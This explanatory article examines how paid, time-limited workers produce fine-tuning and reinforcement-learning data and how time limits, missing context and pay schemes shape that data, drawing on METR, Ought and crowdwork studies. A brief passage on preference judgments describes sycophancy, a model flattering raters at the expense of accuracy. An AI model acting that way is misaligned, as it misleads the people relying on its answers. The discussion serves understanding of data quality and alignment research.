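# Failure modes of training data made by paid people in short sessions

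## What commissioned training data is and how it enters a model

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. It learns mostly from naturally occurring text, such as recipes and court rulings, which people wrote for other reasons and developers later collected for training. Commissioned data consists of text, judgments or tasks that people produce because someone has asked them to make training data or rewarded them for it. Here, "worker" means anyone who produces commissioned data, from a crowd worker doing small jobs through a website to a practising surgeon.

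In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, nearly all of it naturally occurring. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries responses or actions, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Commissioned data enters mainly in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which have the most influence on how a model responds to people.

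The people who make this data are paid, follow instructions, and usually work to a time budget, which is the time the buyer allows or pays for on one item. Any of these conditions can affect the data, and training may pass the effects on to the model.

### One request, two answers

For example, a lawyer answers the request "explain why this contract clause is risky" in a letter to her client, a small software firm. The clause is a supplier's promise to cover all losses "in connection with the services". She has read the whole contract, so she knows that the liability cap two pages later does not apply to this promise. She also knows what the firm's insurance covers. She writes that the missing cap worries her more than the word "all", proposes a change, and adds that she would accept the clause as it stands if the customer compromised on payment dates. She tells the client that she is unsure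 how a court would read "in connection with".

A worker gets the same request in a browser window, with the clause and nothing else, and has 20 paid minutes to answer. The style guide requires a one-line opening, bullet points with headings, a neutral tone and a closing recommendation to consult a professional. The worker correctly writes that the clause is broad, that it sets no limit and that "in connection with" is vague.

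The worker's answer is shallow because it leaves out considerations that the same person could have reached with more time or with the rest of the contract. It is also stylised, because its form comes from the style guide and would have been the same for a clause about parking. "Unrepresentative" describes a whole dataset. If ten thousand answers come from people who happened to take this kind of job, and all concern clauses taken out of their contracts, then the mix of writers, questions and answers differs from the mix that the developer wants the model to handle.

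These faults can occur separately. A worker with a whole day might still write to the template, and a 20-minute answer may be just what a reader in a hurry needs. Not everything depends on who is writing, since one person could write both answers in the same week. Sara Kubik, for example, is an attorney with her own practice who does contract AI training work in slow months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026.

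### The four products

A demonstration is a response that a person writes for a model to imitate. Developers use demonstrations in fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the answer piece by piece, much as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to make training data. Several hundred people made up questions that a chatbot's users might ask and wrote the ideal answers.

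A reasoning trace is a written record of the steps taken towards an answer. It can go into fine-tuning in the same way, with the steps placed before the conclusion. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, observe that people rarely set out their thinking step by step unless asked, and that datasets of human reasoning typically mix traces from many individuals, so they don't show how any one person works. Models now write many traces themselves, and training on problems with checkable answers can produce reasoning-like behaviour without any human trace to copy.

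A preference judgment, which is a rater's choice between two or more model responses, requires less writing from the worker. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described the job as comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and the scores then guide reinforcement learning. This training passes on raters' tastes as well as their knowledge. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, the result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell its user or rater what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

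The remaining product is a task together with a way of scoring attempts at it. Scoring can be automatic for software because a computer can check whether code runs. Few other kinds of work have such a clear test. No objective test settles whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, as 科技迷M points out, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, or lists of criteria for good work. A rubric for the contract clause might award points for noticing the missing cap and deduct points for inventing a statute. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task, a grader (often another model) applies the rubric, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Some suppliers also build the software in which the model practises. The Information describes startups that make imitations of programs such as Excel and Salesforce for this purpose.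 The industry calls a practice setting, together with its tasks and scoring, a reinforcement learning environment.

A gap in a rubric affects the model differently from a gap in a demonstration, because a rubric gives the model no text to copy. If a rubric omits a consideration, the model gets no reward for raising it and has no bad example to imitate.

### From the brief to the model

A developer might find that its model gives poor advice on contracts and decide to buy data. At some developers, a single team or even one researcher makes the deal with a supplier, while at OpenAI a central data team manages these relationships, according to The Information. The supplier turns the order into a project, recruits people and passes the instructions on to them.

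Workers often never learn whom they are writing for. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier's clients and projects had code names such as "Jellyfish Rubrics", and that most workers did not know who the client was. At Mercor, managers of Katya, the pseudonymous copywriter in 科技迷M's account, spoke only of "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. Unlike the lawyer in the example above, who knew her reader, these workers have to infer theirs from the instructions.

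The worker then writes the item. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) defines a "task" as a self-contained unit of labour in which a contractor evaluates, corrects or generates data. On Katya's project, each task consisted of a sample question, the ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, in that order. Each took several hours, so the 20 minutes in the example is not universal. Software may check the item before the worker can submit it. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch that the system had flagged two problems in a document, but the teacher could find only one. On Katya's project, other workers then reviewed the finished item.

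Workers may be paid by the hour, with software recording their time, or by the item, and some projects pay a reduced rate or nothing for work that runs over the time limit. After delivery, the developer can use an item's question and answer for fine-tuning and its question and rubric for reinforcement learning. The delivered item is a few hundred words of text, so unless the supplier kept separate records, nobody can tell how long the worker had or what a reviewer changed.

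### The size of the trade

Developers publish little about the training data they buy. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field in The Verge, found no good statistics and relied on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders. These estimates put AI laboratories' spending on such data at over $10 billion in 2025, most of it by about five companies. Investors in a booming industry have reasons to think it is large, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

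The figures for individual developers are second-hand reports of planned spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and reinforcement learning environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog. Its research and development cost roughly $19 billion in 2025, according to audited figures reported by the Financial Times and cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), so the 2025 plan would be about 5% of that. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025, according to a report in The Information cited by Epoch AI. For comparison, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The two plans total about $2 billion, which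 is hard to reconcile with the estimate of $10 billion from about five buyers unless the others spent far more or that estimate covers more kinds of work.

Counts of workers also suggest a large industry with unclear boundaries. Mint reported that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. By June 2026, Mercor put its gross revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI"). The growth of expert work has not displaced cheaper work. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, agrees that the big money has moved to specialists, but quotes Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and sees no decline in the older low-paid workforce.

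Commissioned data is a tiny share of training data by volume. Willison (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens (words, parts of words, and their equivalents in images and sound). If the whole $10 billion had bought only writing, at $50 an hour and 1,000 tokens an hour, it would have produced 200 billion tokens, less than half of one percent of Inkling's training data. These rates are invented, but no plausible choice would make the share large, so commissioned data matters because of where it enters training.

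### What training pulls the model towards

Let *q* be the distribution of the examples in the dataset: for a given question *x*, how often the workers' answer would be *y*. Let *p* be the distribution that the developer wanted, and *m* the model's own. Fine-tuning on demonstrations adjusts *m* so as to maximise the average log-probability of the examples, and that average breaks into two parts:

average of log *m*(*y* | *x*) over *q* = −H(*q*) − KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

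H(*q*), the entropy, measures how varied the workers' answers are and does not depend on the model. KL(*q* ‖ *m*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the workers'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The only way to raise the average is therefore to bring *m* closer to *q*, and the developer's *p* does not appear in the expression.

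Suppose good advisers would refer to the rest of the contract in 60 answers out of 100, but the workers, most of whom never saw the rest, do so in 10. If *a* is the model's probability of making such a reference, training maximises 0.1 log *a* + 0.9 log(1 − *a*), which is highest at *a* = 0.1. Buying more answers of the same kind makes the estimate of 0.1 more precise but does not move it towards 0.6.

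Actual training stops short of that maximum. The model already has habits from pretraining when fine-tuning begins, the developer trains it for a limited number of steps, and users then ask it things that no worker wrote about. So a difference between *q* and *p* does not necessarily cause a defect in the model. One has to find where the two differ and then check whether the model learns the difference. It probably won't learn one worker's odd spelling from among thousands of other examples, but it is much more likely to learn a closing line that the style guide required in all of them.

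Researchers call a regular difference like this an annotation artifact, meaning a pattern that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the task it should represent. A common check is the partial-input test, in which researchers hide information needed for the task and check whether a model can still predict the answer. With the contract data, one could delete every clause and have a model predict which risks the worker listed. If it predicts them well, the answers depend on something other than the clauses.

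Preference judgments fit the same scheme, with choices in place of answers. A reward model *r* commonly turns two scores into a probability,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

and training raises the average log-probability of the choices that the raters made. The reward model thus moves towards the raters' *q*. Reinforcement learning, however, does not try to match a distribution. It looks for responses with high scores, so a mild tilt in the ratings can grow into a strong habit.

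### Why natural text is not a neutral standard

Naturally occurring text does not supply *p*, so it cannot serve as the standard for measuring commissioned data. The lawyer's letter, for example, is confidential, and no developer's web crawler will reach it. What the open web offers on such clauses is more likely to be law firms' articles, written to attract clients, or forum posts by people already in a dispute. People who publish differ from those who do not, and they have search rankings, editors and reputations to think about. An associate who drafts a blog post between two meetings also has a time budget.

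Finished text also leaves out most of the thinking that went into it. Gu and colleagues wanted to test whether models can imitate the way a particular researcher thinks. They lacked direct records of that thinking, so they used the introductions of published papers by 217 researchers in artificial intelligence. They acknowledge that discussion with peers, revision and the conventions of the discipline shaped these texts, but they hold that the texts still approximate how an author reasons. That may be good enough for their comparison, but the average introduction in their collection has 625 tokens, and the part that gives the motivation has 73. That part states the motive the author ended up with and usually leaves out the approaches that failed along the way.

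Gu and colleagues deliberately chose influential scholars as the 100 researchers whose papers people annotated by hand, reasoning that these scholars' writing may contain more principled thought. The choice is sensible for their purpose, but it means one can learn little from the collection about how an ordinary researcher works through a problem.

One advantage of commissioned data over published text is that the buyer can ask for the reasoning people don't publish, including their false starts and doubts. That is a good reason to pay for reasoning traces. How much of this reasoning a worker can supply depends first on the time allowed.

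## What short time limits leave out

The worker who had 20 minutes for the contract clause could not have read the contract even if the supplier had attached it. At two minutes a page, a 30-page contract takes an hour. A careful adviser would then need more time to look things up, try other interpretations when the first fails, and revise the answer. A worker with a short limit still has to submit something, so they write an answer and skip the reading, research and revision.

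A reasoning trace from a short session leaves out whatever the worker didn't have time to think of. Suppose a lawyer misreads a definition in the fifth minute and only notices in the fortieth, when two clauses seem to contradict each other. If she has an hour, she goes back and corrects her answer, but if she has only 20 minutes, she submits a wrong answer that looks finished, and the data contains neither the discovery nor the correction. Short limits can also discourage workers from abandoning a failed approach, because someone with three minutes left has a good reason to keep a first idea that they would otherwise drop.

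These are inferences about what fits into a session, and how much they matter depends on the task. A short time limit matters less for choosing the politer of two emails, for example, because most people can do that in a minute.

### Reading time and useful time

A simple model shows why a limit can cost more than the minutes it removes. Let *b* be the time budget and *c* the reading time, meaning the minutes a person needs to understand the task and whatever others have already done on it. The useful time is *b* − *c*. If a task needs *W* minutes of useful work and people take turns at it, then

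number of people *n* = *W* / (*b* − *c*), rounded up

total time = *W* + *nc*

If each person has a 10-minute limit and spends 8 minutes reading, they do only 2 minutes of useful work. An hour of useful work then takes 30 people and 300 minutes, including 240 minutes of reading. With a 60-minute limit, it takes two people and 76 minutes, because the second person can stop after 16.

If *c* is at least as long as *b*, nobody has time left for useful work, and adding people does not help. The work can continue only if someone separates out a sub-task that takes less time to understand, and that person has to know the whole task well enough to see where to divide it. In the contract example, whoever copied the clause into the browser window divided the task this way and left out the liability cap.

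The model overstates what short sessions can produce in a chain because it keeps *c* fixed. In a chain, each person leaves notes for the next, so the reading time grows. Suppose the first person needs *c*₀ minutes to read the task and each later person needs *g* minutes more than the one before. The chain stalls once reading takes up the whole budget, after roughly (*b* − *c*₀)² / (2*g*) minutes of useful work. If *c*₀ is four minutes and *g* is half a minute, a ten-minute budget yields a total of 39 useful minutes, however many people join, and a 20-minute budget yields 264. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how doubling a short budget can much more than double a chain's useful work.

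In the model, useful minutes are also interchangeable, so two minutes from each of 30 people equal an hour from one person. This may be roughly right for checking a list of addresses but is unlikely to hold for a proof.

### How long it takes to learn the context

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) includes some measurements of reading time, although the study was about a different question. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, paid software professionals to do tasks that AI systems would also attempt, and its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. For a ten-minute task, *c* would therefore be between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes. The designers had chosen tasks that needed little background, yet people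 still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

Ordinary work needs more background than that. METR also took five real issues from one of its own code repositories and compared its contractors with the staff who maintain the code. It had times for both groups on four pieces of work.

| Piece of work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Difference |
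|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16 | 76 min |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its samples | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 88 min |

A score of 1 meant that a maintainer would accept the work as it stood, and 0.25 meant that it needed changes first. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they often did not know the tools and techniques that this code relied on.

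*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the gap as a factor of 5 to 18. The differences in the last column may be more informative, because they range only from 64 to 93 minutes while the ratios vary more than threefold. That looks more like a fixed start-up time than a general slowness. Four attempts are too few to settle the matter, particularly as one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue and another handed in work that was not ready. For longer work, a reply to the online post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* similarly argues that someone without the background might need two months for a one-month task, or perhaps six in a very tricky field, but not 5 to 18 months.

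If a worker needs about 80 minutes to understand this code before doing anything useful, a one-hour session produces no useful work, while an eight-hour day leaves about 400 minutes for it. A buyer who tested only time limits of 10, 20 and 40 minutes might conclude that extra time makes no difference.

Missing context affected how people judged work as well as how they did it. When METR had several people score the same solutions, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91% and the contractors' at only 50% to 60%. The contractors spent an average of 8 minutes on each solution and the maintainers 3.5, but the extra time did not make up for not knowing the code. Workers who give preference judgments often lack context too, and the answers they compare may come from a model that training has made more convincing than correct.

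Some of the context a worker lacks is about the job itself, such as what the labels mean, which cases are borderline and what tends to go wrong. People learn this by doing the job. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who labelled dialogues in which one speaker tries to influence an adolescent. The annotators chose from 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described the speaker's intentions, the listener's reactions and the likely consequences. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again from scratch in the last week. Five people labelled each of the repeated texts, so the study had two sets of labels for 150 texts.

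The annotators' average time per text fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and they kept only about 65% of their earlier technique labels. The number of consequences per text rose from 2.3 to 3.3 among the psychologists and communication experts, but barely changed among the adolescents, parents and teachers. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the change was not statistically significant.

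Markiewicz and colleagues then tested whether the later labels made better training data. They put labelled examples into the prompt of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, and measured how much its labels for the other dialogues overlapped with the annotators' labels. With 30 examples, the overlap was 0.521 for the early labels and 0.536 for the later ones. With three examples, there was almost no difference. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.268 when fine-tuned on the early labels and 0.275 when fine-tuned on the later ones.

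The gains are small but consistently in the same direction. They may not reflect better judgment, because the test labels came from the same annotators, who produced them in the middle two weeks. If the group had settled into shared habits by then, its later labels would match the test better whether or not they were more accurate, and there were no independently correct answers to check them against. The gains could also come from the question-and-answer session the annotators attended after the first round, or from seeing the 30 texts for the second time. When the researchers accepted any technique that two annotators had chosen, instead of requiring three, the difference between early and late labels was no longer meaningful.

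Even so, the study suggests that a worker's time on the project matters as well as the time spent on each label. Someone in their fourth week can produce a different label in six minutes than someone on their first day, and a project that replaces its workers every few days will only collect labels from beginners.

### Passing work along a chain

If one person cannot have a long session, several people might share the work. Ought, an organisation that researched ways of using machine learning for deliberation, tested this in its Relay experiment between September and November 2018. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. One problem is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem, make notes in a shared document and write code.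 The next player took over the notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The players were 103 volunteer programmers. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people.

The low success rate may partly reflect the time limit. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. Many chains therefore stopped before a lone programmer would have finished, and some of the 36 unsolved problems were abandoned early. On one of them, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one in the eighth decimal place.

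In the longest chain, forty-one people worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers for a total of nearly seven hours. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and that line was still there when the last player finished. The bug was probably one of the reasons the chain failed. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a large program, and ten minutes was hardly enough for either. Adding new code was much easier, so the program could keep growing while the mistake remained.

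One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few turns in which reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole ten minutes. In the model's terms, *c* had reached *b*. The same player made the most progress when somebody earlier in the chain had written out a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Players also developed conventions, such as striking out dead ends and putting labels in square brackets, to show others which notes to skip. On at least one problem, players spent several turns mainly tidying up.

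Relay had no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Its organisers said only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient this way on this kind of problem, and thought practice might improve the results. The players were unpaid, so the experiment tells us about the effect of time, not pay. It is still a useful record of how short sessions go wrong when participants are competent and willing.

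### Splitting hard thinking into short pieces

Relay was an early test of a more ambitious idea, the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. The hypothesis is that people can do complex thinking this way, with each person working briefly on a piece they can understand without knowing the rest. This goes further than ordinary division of labour. An engineer who designs a steering column knows it will go into a car, but a person who solves one piece of a physics problem might not know that their piece has anything to do with physics.

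The idea attracted researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, because long deliberation is expensive to record. One proposal for building a powerful but trustworthy system was to train it to imitate people. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) argued that this is only promising if the system imitates deliberate judgments rather than snap ones. A developer can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years.

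Iterated distillation and amplification was meant to get around the limits of short sessions. A developer first trains a model to imitate short pieces of human work. In the amplification step, many copies of the model tackle a harder question together, each taking a sub-question. In the distillation step, the developer trains a new model to produce the group's answer directly. The next round uses copies of this new model. Supporters hoped people could keep checking the system because its parts would exchange messages in plain language. The method can compete with other ways of building AI only if short pieces of thinking add up to long ones. If they don't, developers will have strong reasons to use something more capable and perhaps less safe.

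Ought (2020) tested part of the hypothesis in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and a colleague added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and the claim counted as true only if all its steps passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

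Judges who saw only the claims could not tell which were true. The method classified 65% of the claims correctly when the arguments had one layer of quotations, and 69% when they also had subclaims. Ought does not consider the difference between those figures established. Both figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose how to combine the judgments after seeing the data, separately for each kind of argument. To get 69%, they had to rely almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. Three other settings gave 55%, 59% and 67%. At its best, the method accepted only one false claim, but it recognised only 10 of the 24 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

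One error involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The claim seemed plausible because the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations. Someone who read the whole review would have learned that one of them was a college graduate and that the critic was calling adults immature. Quotations were limited to 200 characters, so no single one could easily show this when the evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000. True claims could also be hard to support with short quotations. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word.

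This experiment limited how much text the judges saw, not how long they worked, so it isolates the loss of context. Ought suggested several improvements, including larger arguments and rebuttals that could contain explanations or claims as well as quotations, but had not tried them when it published. It also acknowledged that its staff had written the claims with this kind of argument in mind, and that some judges had seen more than one step of the same argument.

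The results of a related experiment were even less encouraging for short sessions. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people with limited access to a passage read arguments for two possible answers, followed by counter-arguments. This did not help them answer correctly. Earlier work with a single argument for each answer had found no improvement either.

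Critics of factored cognition have a more basic objection, which is that people may not realize something they know is relevant until they read the part it bears on. A lawyer may remember an old dispute only when she reaches the payment schedule on page 20. She could not have listed that memory in advance, and if somebody else reads page 20, nothing reminds her of it. Defenders can answer that a better system would pass more context between the pieces, but then every participant has more to read and the sessions have to get longer again.

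Critics also object that nobody has shown a group of people with limited time solving, say, the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them has read. Defenders say they never expected a small group to manage it. They think the problem would have to be split into an enormous number of pieces, with software doing much of the splitting and storing answers for reuse. Some also point out that Ought chose experiments whose success would have supported a case for safety, so a failure did not show that the approach was impossible.

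The human experiments were too small to refute the hypothesis, but they did not give it much support either. The burden of proof seems clearer for commissioned data, because a supplier who collects ten-minute answers usually has no elaborate system for combining them, and without one the data is still only a collection of short answers.

Another concern is that people who behave sensibly for ten minutes might not do so if they had far more power, and a system built from many such sessions could inherit this weakness. One reply is that the work in each session only needs to be cheap and honest, not wise. Honest here means that the person answers the question they were given and pursues no other aim.

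### When people get more time

A developer could try to predict slow thinking from quick thinking instead of splitting it up. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of deciding whether a politician's statement is true, where one well-researched label might take five hours. The plan was to buy a few slow judgments and many quick ones, and have an algorithm use the quick ones as rough labels. That required a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions at different speeds, so Evans and colleagues made one.

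The study had two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the political task, they judged whether a public figure's statement was true and could search the web. Everyone answered three times, each time with a probability. The estimation task allowed 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180, while the periods for the political task were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people took part and gave roughly 25,000 judgments, about 70% of them on the estimation task.

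The slow answers were more accurate on average. People often started near 50% and moved towards a firm answer over time, while those who started out confident tended to keep their initial answers. But the difference between quick and slow answers was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and they concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be good for testing predictions of slow judgments.

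The small gap between quick and slow answers made the researchers' prediction results less informative. On the estimation task, a method that pooled everybody's answers to each question had a squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers during training, the error rose only to 0.114. Quick answers had preserved more than half of the improvement at a fraction of the cost, but they are bound to be good substitutes for slow ones when the two are nearly the same. A buyer can't tell from this result what would happen on a question where an hour's research reverses the first impression.

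For questions like these, extra time within the first few minutes may matter less than one would think. Someone who has no idea what a blue whale weighs will not find out by thinking about it for another three minutes.

The experiment cannot support a broader conclusion, because it controlled the time people were allowed and not the time they used. Participants could finish early, and a "slow" judgment on a very easy or very hard question might have taken 30 seconds or less. Even the full eight minutes on the political task is far less than five hours. Each person had also given a quick answer before the slower periods began, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Evans and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the tasks. They recommended questions that need more thought and research, and on which a little extra work improves the answer a little, because people are unwilling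 to keep working when they doubt it will help.

The participants mattered too. The researchers first ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but found it hard to design a payment scheme that encouraged people to make an honest effort, instead of entering 50% every time, and also kept them from looking up the answers to the estimation questions. For the main experiment, they instead used social media to recruit unpaid volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

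## How payment and checking affect effort

The researchers who ran that pilot could count workers' answers, but they couldn't see how hard anyone had thought. Most buyers of commissioned data can likewise count items, words and minutes easily, but they can't easily tell whether a lawyer looked for a second reading of a clause before she wrote about the first.

### Paying for what can be counted

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal cannot fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends the theory to jobs with several parts and discusses a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic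 skills on the test. The model shows how the critics could be right. If nobody can measure the rest of the job, a fixed wage may be the best contract, even when the test is a good measure of what it covers.

In a version with two tasks, a worker divides their attention between volume, *t*₁, and care, *t*₂. The buyer has an imperfect measure of each, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and pays

wage = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂

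where *β* is fixed and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the rates for volume and care. The effort costs the worker *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends on their total attention and not on how they divide it. Another minute is therefore equally tiring wherever it goes, and the worker spends it where it earns more. If the buyer has no measure of care, *α*₂ is zero, and a higher rate for volume draws attention away from care.

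The buyer could also pay for care, but if care is measured poorly, the worker's income depends partly on luck. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the risk from the second one costs the worker ½*rα*₂²*σ*², where *r* is how much they dislike risk and *σ*² is the variance of the error. This variance is large when the bonus depends on one reviewer's opinion and reviewers disagree. The buyer then does better to lower *α*₂, and has to lower *α*₁ as well to stop the worker from rushing. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, Holmstrom likewise advised weaker incentives when an employee might otherwise concentrate on whatever is easy to measure.

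A fixed wage only works if people do a decent job without a reward for each piece. Another option is to split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. A supplier might pay one person by the item to copy out contract clauses and another by the hour to assess them. But splitting the work can take away context, as it did for the worker who never saw the liability cap.

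### When a shortcut pays

Suppose an item pays $10 and takes 30 minutes to do properly or 10 minutes by a shortcut. Careful work earns $20 an hour. If reviewers detect a shortcut with probability *d*, and a rejected item earns nothing, the shortcut earns

6 × $10 × (1 − *d*) = $60(1 − *d*) an hour.

This is more than $20 whenever *d* is below two thirds. If reviewers catch half of all shortcuts, the worker who takes them still earns $30 an hour, and half of what that worker submits ends up in the dataset.

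The result changes if the worker has more to lose than the $10. Let *L* be the cost of being caught, such as the income a worker loses between removal from one project and finding another. The shortcut then earns 6 × [10(1 − *d*) − *dL*] dollars an hour, and it only pays if

*d* < 20 / (30 + 3*L*).

If *L* is $10, the threshold falls from two thirds to one third. If *L* is $50, which is two and a half hours' pay, it falls to one ninth. A damaged reputation has the same effect if other buyers can see it. These threats are weak when the project is about to end or when a worker can easily open another account.

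Professional pride can be enough to make a worker do the job properly even with no checking, provided the worker would give up at least $6.67 an item to avoid submitting poor work. If half of poor work is detected, the threshold falls to $1.67.

Checkers also reject good work by mistake. If they reject one careful item in ten, and each rejection costs the worker the fee plus $50, a careful worker earns only $8 an hour. Some careful workers will leave, so a supplier that raises penalties to improve quality could lose the people it most wants to keep.

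The calculation uses a single *d*, but reviewers catch some shortcuts much more often than others. They almost always notice a missing heading but hardly ever notice that the writer failed to consider another interpretation, because the finished answer may look the same. Stricter checking can therefore improve the visible parts of an answer while workers take shortcuts on the rest.

### Experiments on pay

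In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do them better. Those workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt better rewarded. Paying by quota, however, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that pay could improve accuracy too. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling errors. Everyone's base pay was $0.50. One group had no bonus, another received an extra $1 for submitting anything, and a third received the $1 only for finding 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Some workers in each group were also told that finding one error would guarantee their base pay.

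Without the guarantee, workers with either the conditional or the unconditional bonus found an average of 1.3 more errors than those with no bonus. This improvement is modest, about 6% of the planted errors, and both results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The conditional bonus costs the buyer less than giving the same amount to everyone, because not every worker earns it.

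The guarantee had the opposite effect. Among workers with no bonus, those who knew that finding one error was enough to be paid found 1.5 fewer errors. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers on Mechanical Turk already see ordinary payments as dependent on performance, because they expect requesters to reject very poor work. A larger payment therefore gives them more to lose. This could explain why the earlier experiments had different results, since their tasks were easy or their instructions made the required standard clearer.

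Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer did better. A review of 74 laboratory papers similarly found that incentives improved performance when extra effort did. For example, a bonus might persuade a proofreader to read the page again, but it won't help someone who has no idea what a blue whale weighs. Before offering a bonus, buyers can check whether slower workers produce better answers.

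Studies of bonus size are harder to interpret. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that size alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses in that study ranged from 4 to 32 cents on base pay of one cent, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' full effort, and no group worked without a bonus. Another study compared 14 incentive schemes and found little difference between them, but its bonus was only 3 cents on base pay of 30 cents.

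A very small bonus may even worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini gave students questions from intelligence tests and found that a tiny payment for each correct answer led to worse results than no payment, while a larger one led to better results. One explanation is that money displaces other motives. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, says that payment can displace curiosity, but that clear feedback and transparent payment rules can help prevent this.

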